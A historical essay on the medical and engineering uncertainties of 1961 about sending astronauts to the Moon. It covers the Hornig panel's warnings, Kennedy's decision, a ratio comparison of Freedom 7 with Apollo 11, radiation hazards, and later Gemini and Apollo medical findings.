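The panel gave fire its own section because both the cabin and the suit contained pure oxygen. Engineers had sealed the electrical switches, arranged for the explosive devices to vent outward, and removed combustible materials where they could, but the astronaut's suit could still burn. In space, his best defence was to put out a fire by letting the oxygen escape. The panel singled out the period before launch, when technicians filled the capsule with pure oxygen at full atmospheric pressure, about three times the pressure used in flight. The astronaut could not put out a fire the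 same way on the launch pad, because opening a valve there would not create a vacuum. The panel asked for a test in which engineers blew off the emergency hatch with oxygen inside. Three Apollo astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in pure oxygen in 1967.

### "These uncertainties are awesome"

The panel's sharpest criticism concerned medicine, though it called the work of Mercury's small medical staff exemplary. Without measurements of how hard the training tests had strained the astronauts, it wrote, nobody knew whether they were "likely to border on respiratory and circulatory collapse and shock". They might also lose consciousness, have seizures, or be disabled by poor breathing or overheating. The panel called these uncertainties "awesome" and said the size of the risk was "a matter for clinical impression and not for scientific projection".

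The panel wrote that it had "reluctantly" come to consider the clinical side of the programme inadequate, and that several of Mercury's own consultants agreed. Pitts (1985), in *The Human Factor*, a NASA history of space medicine, reports instead that the panel found the medical preparations for Mercury fully adequate. Jennings and Charles quote the passage with only small changes, including leaving out the word "shock".

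The panel argued that passing a test did not show how much strength a man had to spare. Two men might both finish a centrifuge run alert and able to work the controls, one with steady blood pressure and the other close to fainting. An observer who recorded only that they had finished would rate them equally fit. But the second man might collapse if heat, anxiety and several minutes of weightlessness were added. The panel wrote that "apparent health and satisfactory performance are not enough" to predict how someone will respond to a harder situation.

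Besides the puzzling results from monkeys and from Ham, the panel cited incidents involving pilots. Three had died in fighter aircraft, apparently of unexplained medical causes. Other qualified pilots had lost consciousness or had seizures in jets, and one astronaut had been disoriented for two days after a centrifuge run. These cases are more worrying than the animal results because they involved the kind of man NASA had selected. But the panel did not say how many flights pilots had made in total, so the risk cannot be judged from these cases alone.

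The panel had also put "pilot and pilot training" in Class 1, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the pilot might be near collapse. It suggested that the man might be "the most reliable single item in the capsule", and that future designers should make the automatic equipment a backup for him. Perhaps the engineers and the doctors on the panel wrote different sections. The two views are also compatible if the pilot had shown great skill in every test but nobody knew how close the tests had brought him to his limits.

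The panel's recommendations also partly conflicted. It thought a suborbital flight necessary before an orbital one, because ground tests could not reproduce the anxiety of a real flight or five minutes of weightlessness, and because a capsule on a suborbital path was bound to come down within reach of the recovery ships. It did not consider the risk unreasonable, provided NASA first dealt with the known problems. But it also urged a "full-scale crash effort" on the Johnsville centrifuge and at other laboratories, and wanted substantial data before any astronaut flew. NASA could not do this work properly without delaying Shepard's flight, which was scheduled for early May. The panel was more worried about orbital flights, and NASA's own staff agreed that much medical work remained before those.

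### Laboratory scientists and flight surgeons

The dispute began before the panel existed. In January 1959 a committee on space medicine, run jointly by the armed forces and the National Research Council, visited the Space Task Group. Many of its members insisted that no new kind of manned flight was justified until animals had survived it. The Space Task Group replied that it would fly animals, but mainly to test the capsule. Link reports that the committee found this satisfactory but left the impression that it wanted more animal flights.

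These scientists were asking for animal experiments and then controlled measurements on people, as a medical researcher normally would before exposing anyone to a new hazard. Their best example was blood pressure, one of the plainest signs of whether the circulation is coping. An advisory group had recommended measuring it in flight as early as 1958. Stanley White, who headed Mercury's medical team, had wanted to measure it too, but the available devices either failed their tests or were incompatible with the capsule's electronics, so he put the idea aside and reviewed it every six months. In April 1961 NASA hired a firm to look for suitable instruments. The firm's staff visited more than a dozen laboratories in May and found four that might serve. They could hardly have found them in time for Shepard's flight, though a search two years earlier might have.

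The engineers and flight surgeons had learned their method from test flying. A fit, well-trained pilot goes a little higher or faster than anyone has before, doctors examine him, and the results determine the next step. Pilots had reached the edge of space in the X-15 this way, and the engineers believed that a Mercury astronaut would face no greater hazard than an X-15 pilot. NASA's medical staff admitted that some stresses would be more severe than before, but argued that none would greatly exceed what pilots had already experienced. Pitts considers this approach the best compromise available to an agency with a deadline, given that nobody had direct evidence that a short flight would harm a man.

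They also doubted that the scientists would ever be satisfied. Charles Berry, an Air Force doctor assigned to Mercury who later became NASA's chief flight surgeon, remembered the academics as always predicting failure. Whenever a flight disproved one fear, he said, they would answer that astronauts "aren't going to be able to do the next thing". Berry was speaking almost fifty years later, when he knew the outcome. It was also reasonable for the scientists to raise new concerns when the next flight would be a hundred times as long.

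The two camps were less separate than Berry's memory suggests. William Augerson, who designed the medical monitoring for Mercury, would have preferred systematic basic research before anyone flew. According to Pitts, he did not trust the body sensors and expected guesswork to play a large part in deciding whether an astronaut was in trouble. He went along with the plan because there was neither time nor money for the research.

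Disputes over money and authority made the quarrel worse. Clark Randt, an academic neurologist, had run NASA's life-sciences office since March 1960, but the agency's engineers kept him from running Mercury's medical work, and he resigned early in 1961. Some outside scientists had accused NASA of "recklessly endangering" the astronauts. Many of them also wanted NASA to pay for more university research, which the Hornig panel recommended. The Space Task Group had a schedule to protect. These interests do not make either side's argument wrong.

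The test pilots' method was sound for a fifteen-minute flight. Pilots had already experienced nearly all the stresses separately, and more ground tests could not have reproduced the new element, a few minutes of weightlessness. The method gave much less support to a two-week flight to the Moon, because it depends on taking small steps, and in May 1961 nobody had flown longer than Gagarin's 108 minutes.

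### Fifty chimpanzees and one cosmonaut

On 10 April the Space Task Group heard that the Hornig panel was about to demand at least fifty more chimpanzee tests before a man could fly. Gilruth joked that the programme should then move to Africa. Link heard a slightly different version, in which officials proposed shipping centrifuges to Africa, where chimpanzees were plentiful, but she could not tell whether anyone had really said it.

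The rumour may have started with a misunderstanding about centrifuge tests. *Tests Versus Time* mentions fifty chimpanzee "runs", a word engineers also used for centrifuge rides, whereas later writers mention fifty flights. The panel did ask for many more centrifuge measurements, including some to compare primates with men, and somebody could easily have turned that request into fifty rocket launches. NASA could not have carried out fifty launches in time to fly a man in 1961, so such a demand would have amounted to halting the programme for years.

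Jennings and Charles suggest that the panel may have dropped a demand for fifty flights because of Gagarin, since reports that a Soviet cosmonaut had flown were circulating in Moscow on 10 April. The panel's report gives little support to this. It never mentions Gagarin, and it predicts that the Soviet Union "will have carried out" more animal studies than the United States before sending a man up. The panel evidently finished writing before it knew that a man had flown.

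Gagarin's flight still weakened the panel's case. Hornig's doctors had warned that a man might collapse under the combined stresses of spaceflight, and on the day they submitted their report, Gagarin returned from orbit alive and well. Their main complaint remained, since outsiders had no measurements of how much strain he had been under. But a warning about unknown margins was harder to press after someone had survived a longer flight than the one NASA planned. NASA launched Shepard 23 days after Gagarin's flight.

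Kennedy could have stopped that flight but did not. Link looked for a document recording what he thought of the medical warnings and found none. She inferred from his inaction that he had confidence in the mission.

### The advice to Kennedy

On 20 April, eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, or a landing on it, and what the effort would cost. Johnson consulted NASA, the Defense Department and six individuals, none of them a physician: von Braun, an Air Force general, an admiral and three businessmen.

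Johnson replied on 28 April that neither country could yet send a man around the Moon or land one there. He conceded that the Soviets had more experience with large rockets and with sending dogs and men into space, but thought that with a strong effort the United States might land first, in 1966 or 1967. Von Braun wrote to him the next day that the United States had a "sporting chance" of sending a crew around the Moon first. He saw an "excellent chance" of landing first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, and both countries would have to build it from scratch.

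James Webb, NASA's new administrator, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, signed the final recommendation on 8 May, three days after Shepard's flight. They proposed a landing before the end of the decade and argued for it mainly on grounds of national prestige, writing that "man, not merely machines" captured the world's imagination.

All three papers argued from rockets, dates and prestige, and none addressed whether a crew could stand two weeks of weightlessness. Johnson came closest when he mentioned the Soviet flights with dogs and men, but he used them to measure the Soviet lead. The advisers may have thought that Gagarin's and Shepard's flights had settled the question, or they may have expected, as Hornig's first panel had, that doctors would study it during the lunar program. The second view was defensible, because Apollo would have to fly in Earth orbit first and NASA could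 stop if crews fell ill, but it meant that Kennedy would announce a date before anyone knew whether a crew could stand the trip.

Estimates of when a landing might happen differed by as much as nine years:

| Source | Date of a landing |
|---|---|
| NASA's long-range plan, December 1959 | After 1970 |
| Hornig's first panel, December 1960 | About 1975 |
| NASA under Webb, early 1961 | 1969 or 1970 |
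| Johnson, 28 April 1961 | 1966 or 1967, with a strong effort |
| Von Braun, 29 April 1961 | 1967 or 1968, with a crash programme |
| Kennedy, 25 May 1961 | Before 1970 |

The differences came mostly from assumptions about money and urgency. Hornig's first panel had projected NASA's existing plans, while von Braun assumed that the country would put other space projects aside.

Gilruth, whose Space Task Group would be responsible for the spacecraft and the crew, later recalled being aghast when he heard the goal. The group had begun the year with 667 people and had not yet put anyone in orbit.

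## The measured gap between Freedom 7 and a lunar landing

Apollo 11 later made the trip that Kennedy asked for, so its flight data can be used to measure the gap that alarmed Gilruth. *Project Apollo Statistical Tables* (Orloff, 2024) compiles that flight's timings, speeds and distances, mostly from NASA's mission reports. The planners of 1961 had an even longer flight in mind, lasting 14 days, or about 1,300 times as long as Shepard's.

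| Requirement | Freedom 7 | Apollo 11 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 15 min 22 s (922 s) | 195 h 18 min 35 s (703,115 s) | 703,115 ÷ 922 ≈ 763 |
| Weightlessness | 5 min 4 s (304 s) | About 173 h (621,500 s) | 621,500 ÷ 304 ≈ 2,040 |
| Greatest distance from the Earth | 116.5 miles | 242,100 miles | 242,100 ÷ 116.5 ≈ 2,080 |
| Time to get home from the far end of the trip | 10 min 11 s (611 s) | 59 h 55 min (215,700 s) | 215,700 ÷ 611 ≈ 353 |
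| Re-entry speed | 2.3 km/s | 11.03 km/s | 11.03 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 4.8 |
| Energy to lose per kilogram | 2.6 MJ | 60.8 MJ | 4.8 × 4.8 ≈ 23 |
| Peak load on re-entry | 11.6 g | 6.56 g | 6.56 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 0.57 |
| People aboard | 1 | 3 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| Dockings with another craft | 0 | 2 | No ratio |
| Time outside on the Moon | 0 | 2 h 31 min 40 s | No ratio |
| Landings on, and launches from, another body | 0 | 1 of each | No ratio |

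The weightlessness figure applies to Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, the two men who landed. It excludes engine burns and the 21.6 hours they spent on the Moon, where they had a sixth of their normal weight. Michael Collins, who stayed in lunar orbit, was weightless for about 22 hours longer. The distance figure is the farthest the spacecraft got from Earth. Using the Moon's average distance, about 239,000 miles, would give a ratio of 2,050.

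Distance mattered mainly because it determined how long a crew in trouble would take to get home. Shepard would land in the Atlantic ten minutes after his highest point, whatever he did. A crew in lunar orbit would have to fire an engine to start home, and the trip would then take two and a half days.

A returning capsule has to lose its kinetic energy as heat, and that energy grows with the square of its speed. Apollo 11 came back with 23 times as much energy per kilogram as Freedom 7, but only twice as much as Gagarin's capsule, which had returned at about 7.8 km/s. *Re-entry* (Woods, 2011) describes temperatures near 3,000 °C in the air in front of Apollo's command module, the cabin that brought the crew home.

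The Apollo 11 astronauts had an easier re-entry than Shepard did. Freedom 7 fell steeply into thick air and slowed abruptly. Apollo 11 entered the atmosphere at only 6.5 degrees below the horizontal and used some lift to slow down more gradually. It took 15 minutes 29 seconds from the start of re-entry to splashdown, seven seconds longer than Shepard's entire flight.

A ratio can describe only one of the three kinds of gap, the increase engineers had to make in quantities such as flight time and supplies. Astronauts also had to do things nobody had attempted, such as docking, and a ratio can't show how hard those would be because the starting value is zero. The third kind of gap involves conditions such as the radiation far from the Earth, which are missing from the table because Freedom 7 was never exposed to them.

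### Oxygen for three people over eight days

Supplies are the easiest part to scale up. The 28-hour rating of each of Freedom 7's four-pound oxygen bottles assumed one astronaut and, according to Samonski, a cabin that leaked less than 300 cubic centimetres a minute. At the same rate, three people on a flight as long as Apollo 11's would need

3 × 195.3 × (4 ÷ 28) ≈ 84 lb,

or 21 bottles. The second bottle on Freedom 7 was a reserve, so the same margin of safety would take 42.

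This is probably an overestimate, because it triples the oxygen lost to leakage as well as the oxygen breathed. A leak of 300 cubic centimetres a minute loses about 1.6 pounds of oxygen in 28 hours, which leaves 2.4 pounds for the astronaut. Three people in one cabin that leaked no faster than Mercury's would breathe about 50 pounds and lose 11 to the leak, a total of 61 or 62. A larger cabin would probably leak more, and a crew that opened the hatch on the Moon would lose a cabinful of gas each time. Even Mercury's cabin, with only 52 cubic feet of free space, held about 1.4 pounds of gas.

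Either total is small compared with the 6,800 kilograms (15,000 pounds) that the Apollo guidelines allowed for the spacecraft. Eighty-four pounds is half of Shepard's body weight. The lithium hydroxide that absorbed carbon dioxide would weigh about as much, roughly 96 pounds if each 4.6-pound charge served one person for 28 hours.

Cooling water was a bigger problem. Mercury's suit circuit boiled off about 0.7 pounds an hour. At that rate, three people would need about 410 pounds over 195.3 hours, more than ten times what Mercury's 39-pound tank could hold. Apollo's engineers instead used radiators to get rid of most of the heat.

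It is harder to make equipment last. McDonnell's longest test of the life-support system with a man inside ran for 28 hours in October 1960. An earlier attempt at 28 hours, in August, had stopped after eight because the oxygen content had fallen to 75 per cent. Hornig's second panel put the system in its class for 85 to 95 per cent reliability. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of getting through 28 hours, and that faults came at a steady rate. Its chance of getting through Apollo 11's flight would then be

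0.9<sup>195.3/28</sup> ≈ 0.48.

Engineers would have to cut the risk of failure in any 28 hours from 10 per cent to about 0.14 per cent, a seventyfold improvement, to have a 99 per cent chance of completing the whole flight without a failure. Spares and repairs in flight would help, but keeping a spacecraft running seven times as long takes far more than carrying seven times the supplies.

### Acts nobody had attempted

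Shepard had shown that a pilot could point a capsule. Rendezvous, which means bringing two spacecraft together in orbit, also requires the pilot to change the craft's path through a calculated series of burns. If he simply speeds up to catch a target ahead of him, he climbs into a higher orbit, where he takes longer to go round and falls further behind. After lifting off from the Moon, Armstrong and Aldrin took 3 hours 41 minutes to dock with Collins.

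In May 1961 rendezvous had been studied but never attempted. The President's Science Advisory Committee panel had described it in December as still in preliminary study. NASA had wanted $8 million for rendezvous studies in its next budget, but the Bureau of the Budget cut this to about $2 million, although Congress later restored the money. According to *The Transmutation of Mercury*, the Space Task Group discussed a rendezvous flight with a modified Mercury capsule in January 1961, but worried that it might be too hazardous for one man.

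When Kennedy set the goal, NASA had not yet decided whether a landing would need rendezvous, which no one had tried. At a meeting on 5 and 6 January, its managers heard about three routes to the Moon. A giant rocket could fly there directly, several smaller rockets could deliver the parts or fuel to Earth orbit, or a small landing craft could leave a mother ship in lunar orbit and return to it. The managers could not agree on one. A committee under George Low argued in February that rendezvous might bring a landing sooner than any other method. In May a working group proposed a separate programme, costing roughly $1 billion, to learn how to operate in orbit. It asked NASA's program offices for comments and got none.

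All three routes required landing on the Moon and taking off again. Freedom 7 came down under a parachute, which would not work on the Moon because there is no air. Apollo 11's lander had to brake with its engine for 12 minutes 36 seconds and touched down with enough fuel to hover for another 45 seconds.

Lift-off from the Moon was perhaps the part of a landing mission furthest from American experience. Freedom 7 had needed 21 weeks of preparation at Cape Canaveral, and when a power unit in the Redstone failed on launch day, technicians replaced it during a 52-minute hold. On the Moon, two astronauts would have to launch themselves, with advice by radio but no technicians to replace a failed part. Their engine had to start on the first attempt and burn for a little over seven minutes.

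Nobody had worked outside a spacecraft, and the balloonists in pressure suits had mostly sat still. Armstrong and Aldrin's moonwalk lasted almost ten times as long as Freedom 7's whole flight.

### Conditions nobody knew well

Engineers designing the lander had to guess what the lunar surface was like. A Soviet probe had crashed into the Moon in 1959, but no instrument had survived a landing there. Hornig's first panel expected American probes to make a rough landing, with a working seismometer, in 1962 or 1963 and a soft landing between 1964 and 1966. On that schedule, engineers would get measurements of the ground after the lander's design was well under way.

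Weeks of weightlessness posed a different problem because uncrewed probes could not investigate it. Pitts writes that in 1958 doctors could not predict the limits of human tolerance to weightlessness or radiation. In May 1961, the longest anyone had been weightless was still Gagarin's hour or so.

### Radiation in 1961

Freedom 7 provided no useful information about the radiation an Apollo crew would meet, because it stayed below the Van Allen radiation belts, named after the physicist James Van Allen. American satellites had detected the belts in 1958. The Earth's magnetic field traps electrons and protons in two main belts, an inner and an outer one. It also shields people in low orbit from many of the particles that arrive from farther away.

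RAND's *Radiation environment for manned spacecraft* (1963) covered three kinds of particle radiation that required different precautions: particles trapped in Earth's radiation belts, high-energy protons from large solar flares, and galactic cosmic rays.

English, Benson and colleagues (1973) write in *Apollo Experience Report* that specialists recognised the hazard of the Van Allen belts before anyone flew in space. The fairly simple remedy was to keep a crew's orbit below about 300 nautical miles (345 miles) and then cross the belts quickly on the way out. In the summer of 1960, Robert Piland and Stanley White of the Space Task Group told a meeting in Washington that shielding a crew against the inner belt was impracticable, but that moderate protection would be enough for the outer one, according to Popular Science's *Apollo Rocketed Through the Van Allen Belts*.

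Crossing the belts quickly limits the dose, which depends on how long the exposure lasts as well as how intense it is. Apollo 11 was about 4,400 miles up 25 minutes after it left Earth orbit, past the most intense part of the inner belt. After an hour and 50 minutes it had reached 19,000 miles. Engineers in 1961 could calculate a path like this from the laws of motion and combine it with satellite measurements of the radiation to estimate the dose. The estimate could be no more accurate than the measurements, and the belts could change. An American nuclear test in space raised their radiation significantly in 1962, and the high-energy electrons it added were still at a twelfth of their original intensity in 1969.

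Solar eruptions were more worrying because nobody could predict them. The largest particle event recorded by the time English and colleagues wrote was on 12 November 1960, six months before the speech. They estimated that it would have given astronauts inside the command module 60 to 100 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) to the skin and 10 to 30 rads to the bone marrow and other blood-forming organs. Other estimates for the skin went as high as 270 rads. Apollo's limits were 400 rads for the skin and 50 for the blood-forming organs, so a crew in the command module would probably have finished the flight safely. The dose would have been significantly higher in the thin-walled lander or in a spacesuit.

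By the time of the landings, NASA had a network of observatories watching the Sun. Particles typically arrived two to four hours after the first sign of an eruption, and the dose usually took about eight more hours to peak. Astronauts could use that time to return to the command module. Even then, nobody could guarantee before launch that the Sun would stay quiet for a week.

Apollo 11's crew received an average skin dose of 0.18 rads, but no major solar event occurred during that flight, so the low dose does not show that the fears of 1961 were exaggerated. According to NASA, solar eruptions in August 1972, between the last two landings, would have exposed astronauts in orbit or on the Moon to dangerous levels of radiation.

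Cosmic rays were a smaller concern for a short trip. English and colleagues gave a rate of about one milliroentgen an hour between the Earth and the Moon, or roughly 0.2 roentgens over 195 hours. They considered the biological effects unknown but probably minor for exposures of less than a few years.

### Do minutes of flight measure readiness?

The ratio of 763 arguably makes the lunar commitment look more reckless than it was, because a spacecraft spends most of a lunar trip coasting, and the physics of coasting doesn't change with time. Apollo 11 coasted to the Moon for 73 hours, apart from two engine burns of about three seconds each and small thruster firings. After it reached Earth orbit, the main engines of its rocket, spacecraft and lander ran for about 35 minutes in total.

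Missile engineers already had experience with engines, guidance and heat shields, and their rockets had flown many times without crews. Test flying also provided relevant experience. *Results of Inflight Pilot Performance Studies for the MR-4 Flight*, part of NASA's report on the second crewed Redstone flight, found Shepard's performance essentially in line with that of pilots flying weightless arcs in aircraft. Shepard compared weightlessness to riding in the back seat of an F-100F, according to *Suborbital Flights into Space*. His flight confirmed a prediction based on aircraft tests, and those tests deserve some weight in any assessment of that experience.

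The obvious reply is that none of this bore on long flights by people, such as whether a man could stand up after eight days without weight. Other tests did last longer, and using them for comparison shrinks the ratio dramatically:

| Evidence available in May 1961 | Duration | 195.3 h ÷ duration | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom 7 | 15 min 22 s | 763 | Time |
| Vostok 1 | 108 min | 109 | Time, and detailed medical data |
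| Belka and Strelka in orbit | 24 h | 8 | A human being |
| McDonnell's life-support test | 28 h | 7 | Weightlessness and high g |
| Farrell in a sealed cabin | 7 days | 1.2 | Weightlessness and high g |
| Bed rest in plaster casts | 6 to 7 weeks | Less than 0.2 | Full weightlessness |

The ratio of Apollo 11's duration to earlier American experience can be 763 or less than one, depending on what counts as experience. But the tests closest to Apollo 11 in length least resemble a spaceflight. The table therefore supports the reply better than the small ratios suggest, because nobody had combined a human subject, real weightlessness and a duration of several days.

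The ratio of flight times also does not account for the difference between many short flights and one long one. If NASA had repeated Shepard's flight 763 times, the total flight time would have matched Apollo 11's, and engineers would have learned a great deal about how often a Redstone fails and how much astronauts differ. The astronauts would have been weightless for a total of 64 hours, but never for more than about 2 minutes 40 seconds at a time, so doctors would still not know what happens on the second day of weightlessness.

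A single eight-day flight around the Earth would have brought the flight-time ratio down to one and given doctors much of the information they wanted. The crew would still have had no practice landing on the Moon or taking off from it.

The fifteen-minute figure exaggerates the gap in piloting and rocketry, where other experience counted, and does not measure the untried tasks. It is a fairer guide to the medical gap, although Gagarin's flight is a better starting point than Shepard's. Narrowing that gap required keeping someone in orbit for longer. In January 1961 the Space Task Group had discussed an 18-orbit Mercury flight, followed by a flight of 7 to 14 days, which a primate would make first. The Atlas might manage the 18 orbits, but it could not lift the weight required for the longer flight.

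## Evidence from later flights: how the questions of 1961 were answered

An Atlas eventually carried an astronaut for more than 18 orbits when Gordon Cooper flew 22 in May 1963, on the last Mercury flight. The longer flight required a new spacecraft and a larger rocket, the Titan II, which put Frank Borman and James Lovell into orbit for almost fourteen days in December 1965. Their flight, Gemini 7, was part of a two-man programme that flew ten crews in 1965 and 1966 to practise the techniques Apollo would need. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968.

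Several of the effects that doctors measured in astronauts had already appeared in men lying in bed or floating in tanks. This suggests that Charles Berry was too harsh when he wrote in NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo* (1975) that "virtually nothing was known about man in space", except that he could survive, when the country committed itself to the Moon.

### Twenty-seven fears

Jennings and Charles list 27 medical concerns from before Mercury. The table below rates each one by what happened on the flights that followed, mostly those up to Apollo 11. A concern counts as serious if the effect occurred and changed what a crew could do, as tolerable if the effect occurred but crews worked normally, and as unfounded if doctors looked for the effect and did not find it.

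| Fear | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sickness, nausea | Serious | Sickness disrupted Apollo 9 |
| Disorientation | Tolerable | A few Apollo astronauts had brief dizziness or illusions |
| Irregular heartbeat | Tolerable | Doctors saw rare extra beats |
| Rapid heartbeat | Tolerable | Cooper's pulse reached 184 during re-entry |
| High blood pressure | Unfounded | High readings on one Mercury flight were probably an instrument error |
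| Low blood pressure, fainting after flight | Tolerable | Cooper nearly fainted; nobody lost consciousness |
| Reduced blood volume, reduced plasma volume | Tolerable | Losses were small to moderate |
| Reduced tolerance of g | Unfounded | The Gemini 4 crew took 8.2 g after four days in orbit |
| Reduced capacity for exercise | Tolerable | Most returning astronauts recovered within 36 hours |
| Collapsed areas of lung | Tolerable | Shepard's lungs crackled briefly; X-rays after Gemini were clear |
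| Dehydration, weight loss, loss of appetite | Tolerable | All three were common |
| Digestive disturbance | Unfounded | Digestion was normal, apart from motion sickness and infections |
| Urinary retention, excess urination | Unfounded | Urination was normal |
| Muscular incoordination | Unfounded | Crews made fine movements accurately |
| Muscle wasting, loss of bone mineral | Tolerable | Both were slight over two weeks |
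| Kidney stones | Unfounded | Doctors found none |
| Sleepiness, sleeplessness | Tolerable | Crews slept badly, especially on the first night |
| Euphoria, hallucinations | Unfounded | Doctors found neither |

Two of the fears proved serious, 16 tolerable and nine unfounded. Two-thirds therefore came true to some extent, but that figure overstates the list's accuracy. The list covered many of the possible outcomes, including both high and low blood pressure and both sleepiness and sleeplessness, and it had no estimates of how severe each effect would be.

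Doctors also failed to predict some effects of spaceflight. In *Pre-Gemini Medical Predictions Versus Gemini Flight Results*, Berry and Catterson compared the forecasts with the first 2,000 man-hours of American weightlessness. The unpredicted effects they recorded included a loss of red blood cells, irritated eyes and a heavier workload than expected.

### Motion sickness arrives late

The Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov spent a day in orbit in August 1961, ten weeks after Kennedy's speech, and became nauseated, as did later Soviet crews. As a precaution, the Americans gave Mercury astronauts anti-sickness drugs and told them to move their heads carefully, but no American reported motion sickness in orbit during Mercury or Gemini. Several were sick after landing, while their capsules rolled in the sea.

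Berry and Catterson concluded in 1967 that the Soviets seemed to have a problem of their own. Berry and Catterson also thought doctors knew enough by then to expect a normal lunar mission "without being surprised by unforeseen physiologic changes".

On Apollo 8, the first flight to the Moon, in December 1968, all three men unexpectedly felt ill soon after leaving their couches. Borman, who had spent two weeks in Gemini 7 without such trouble, vomited, though a stomach infection may have caused or worsened his symptoms. On Apollo 9, in March 1969, Russell Schweickart vomited without warning after putting on his pressure suit, and again about four hours later in the lunar lander. NASA cut back his spacewalk because vomit inside a sealed helmet could have choked him. He lived on liquids and freeze-dried fruit until the sixth day.

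According to NASA, 11 of the 33 Apollo crew members had symptoms of motion sickness, mostly mild, which usually passed within a few days. Men with a history of motion sickness on Earth were no more likely to have symptoms than those without one. Nine of the 27 men with such a history and two of the six without one had symptoms, a third of each group. Doctors tested Schweickart after his flight and found him no more susceptible than average.

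Chance does not explain why the earlier programmes missed this. If a third of the 19 men who flew in Mercury and Gemini had been prone to sickness, the chance of all of them escaping it would have been

(2/3)<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.00045,

or about one in 2,200. The likely reason is that they could hardly move. Apollo's command module had 210 cubic feet of habitable space, against 52 cubic feet of free space in Mercury, and men who left their couches and turned their heads became ill. White and Laughlin had listed tight straps among the possible reasons for the lack of symptoms on Mercury, and for motion sickness they seem to have been right. More flights in small capsules would not have exposed the problem.

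Some mild cases may also have gone unrecorded. NASA's doctors later wondered whether poor appetites on Gemini had been an early sign of sickness, and Berry noted that some astronauts were reluctant to admit physical problems because doctors might ground them.

Armstrong and Aldrin moved about easily on the Moon, although some people had expected one-sixth of normal gravity to disorient astronauts. No later crew reported dizziness on the Moon.

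### Standing up after a flight

John Glenn made the first American orbital flight on 20 February 1962. He was weightless for 4 hours and 38 minutes, more than fifty times as long as Shepard, and had no trouble seeing, swallowing or working. The first clear medical effect appeared that October, after Walter Schirra's nine-hour flight. When he stood up, his pulse rose and his blood pressure fell more than normal. Cooper had the same trouble after 34 hours in orbit and nearly fainted when he left his capsule.

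Schirra and Cooper both recovered within 7 to 19 hours of landing, according to Berry's *The Medical Support of Manned Space Flight*. Cooper did not take longer to recover, although his flight was almost four times as long. This was mildly reassuring, but two cases could not establish a trend.

Weightlessness may not have been the main cause of the astronauts' weight loss. *Biomedical findings from NASA's Project Mercury* (Carpentier, Charles and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the records of all six Mercury flights and found that the astronauts lost between 1.1 and 3.5 kilograms. The losses correlated more closely with time in the pressure suit (0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) than with time in weightlessness (0.79).

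With only six astronauts, that difference is too small to settle the matter. Ground tests provide better evidence. Men who wore the suit in simulators and on the centrifuge lost an average of 180 grams an hour, and the astronauts lost 179 grams per hour in the suit. Shepard and Virgil Grissom, who made the second suborbital flight, each lost more than a kilogram on a flight with only five minutes of weightlessness. Sweating in a hot suit and drinking too little would explain these losses well. Cooper lost the most, 5.2 per cent of his body weight, and his blood pressure returned to normal as he regained weight, so dehydration probably contributed to his faintness.

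It cannot have been the whole explanation, because the problem continued on Gemini. On a tilt table set at 70 degrees, returning astronauts had pulses 17 to 105 per cent higher than before the flight. The response returned to normal within about 50 hours, however long the men had been in space. The Gemini 7 crew took their suits off for part of the flight, ate better and exercised every day, but their tilt tests still showed a change.

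Pitts reports that before Gemini 7, projections from the four-day and eight-day flights were enough "to scare the pants off you". Borman and Lovell spent almost fourteen days in space on Gemini 7 and came back in better condition than projected. Their bodies may have adapted, or the exercise, food and lighter clothing may have helped. NASA had changed all three at once, so nobody could separate their effects.

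### Blood and bone

The three long Gemini flights produced these measurements:

| | Gemini 4 | Gemini 5 | Gemini 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 4 days | 8 days | Almost 14 days |
| Loss of red cells, command pilot | 12%, later revised to about 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Loss of heel-bone density, both men | 7.8% and 10.3% | 15.1% and 8.9% | 2.9% and 2.8% |

The red-cell figures come from Berry and Catterson. Pitts gives a loss of only 5 per cent for Gemini 7 and takes the improvement as a sign of adaptation, but the command pilot's result does not support that. Doctors at first suspected that pure oxygen was destroying the cells. Later Apollo data suggested that the body was producing them more slowly, because the cells had a normal lifespan. No astronaut became ill from the loss.

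The bone figures came from X-rays, which were hard to compare between laboratories. Researchers doubted that bone could disappear so quickly, and a later evaluation lowered the estimates. With a better instrument, they found no loss in the heel bones of the Apollo 14 and 16 crews, and a loss of perhaps 5 or 6 per cent in two of the three men on Apollo 15. The bed-rest trials had correctly indicated that bones would lose calcium, but a lunar flight was too short for the loss to matter much.

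After Gemini 7, Berry, Coons and colleagues concluded in *Man's Response to Long-Duration Flight in the Gemini Spacecraft* that people could work in space and readapt to Earth, and that flights of 30 days in larger spacecraft were reasonable. Apollo also benefited because most circulatory changes appeared after astronauts returned to Earth, when doctors and a recovery ship were at hand. NASA could not tell whether astronauts' ability to stand upright had already declined during the flight, but it saw no effect on their work on the Moon.

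### Pilots at the controls

Mercury's designers had made the capsule automatic in case the pilot was unable to fly it. On several flights the automatic equipment failed and the pilot took over. Glenn lost the use of a small thruster near the end of his first orbit and controlled the capsule by hand for much of the remaining flight. On Cooper's flight, electrical faults disabled the automatic controls before re-entry. He had been in space for more than 30 hours and took a stimulant on the doctors' advice. He then lined up the capsule by eye, fired the retrorockets by hand and landed about four miles from the recovery ship.

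Scott Carpenter's flight in May 1962 went less well. He fell behind schedule while dealing with a faulty attitude sensor and making observations, and he wasted fuel by leaving two control systems running together, as Shepard had done. His capsule was pointing about 25 degrees to one side when the retrorockets fired, slightly late, and he landed some 250 miles beyond his target. Weightlessness did not impair a pilot's skill, but too many tasks could, as Shepard's crowded five minutes had suggested.

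Rendezvous was hard to fly by instinct. In June 1965, James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini 4 back to the spent upper stage of his rocket by pointing the spacecraft at it and thrusting. The gap kept changing in ways he did not expect, and he gave up after using a great deal of fuel. Six months later, Schirra followed a calculated series of burns in Gemini 6A and came within about a foot of Gemini 7.

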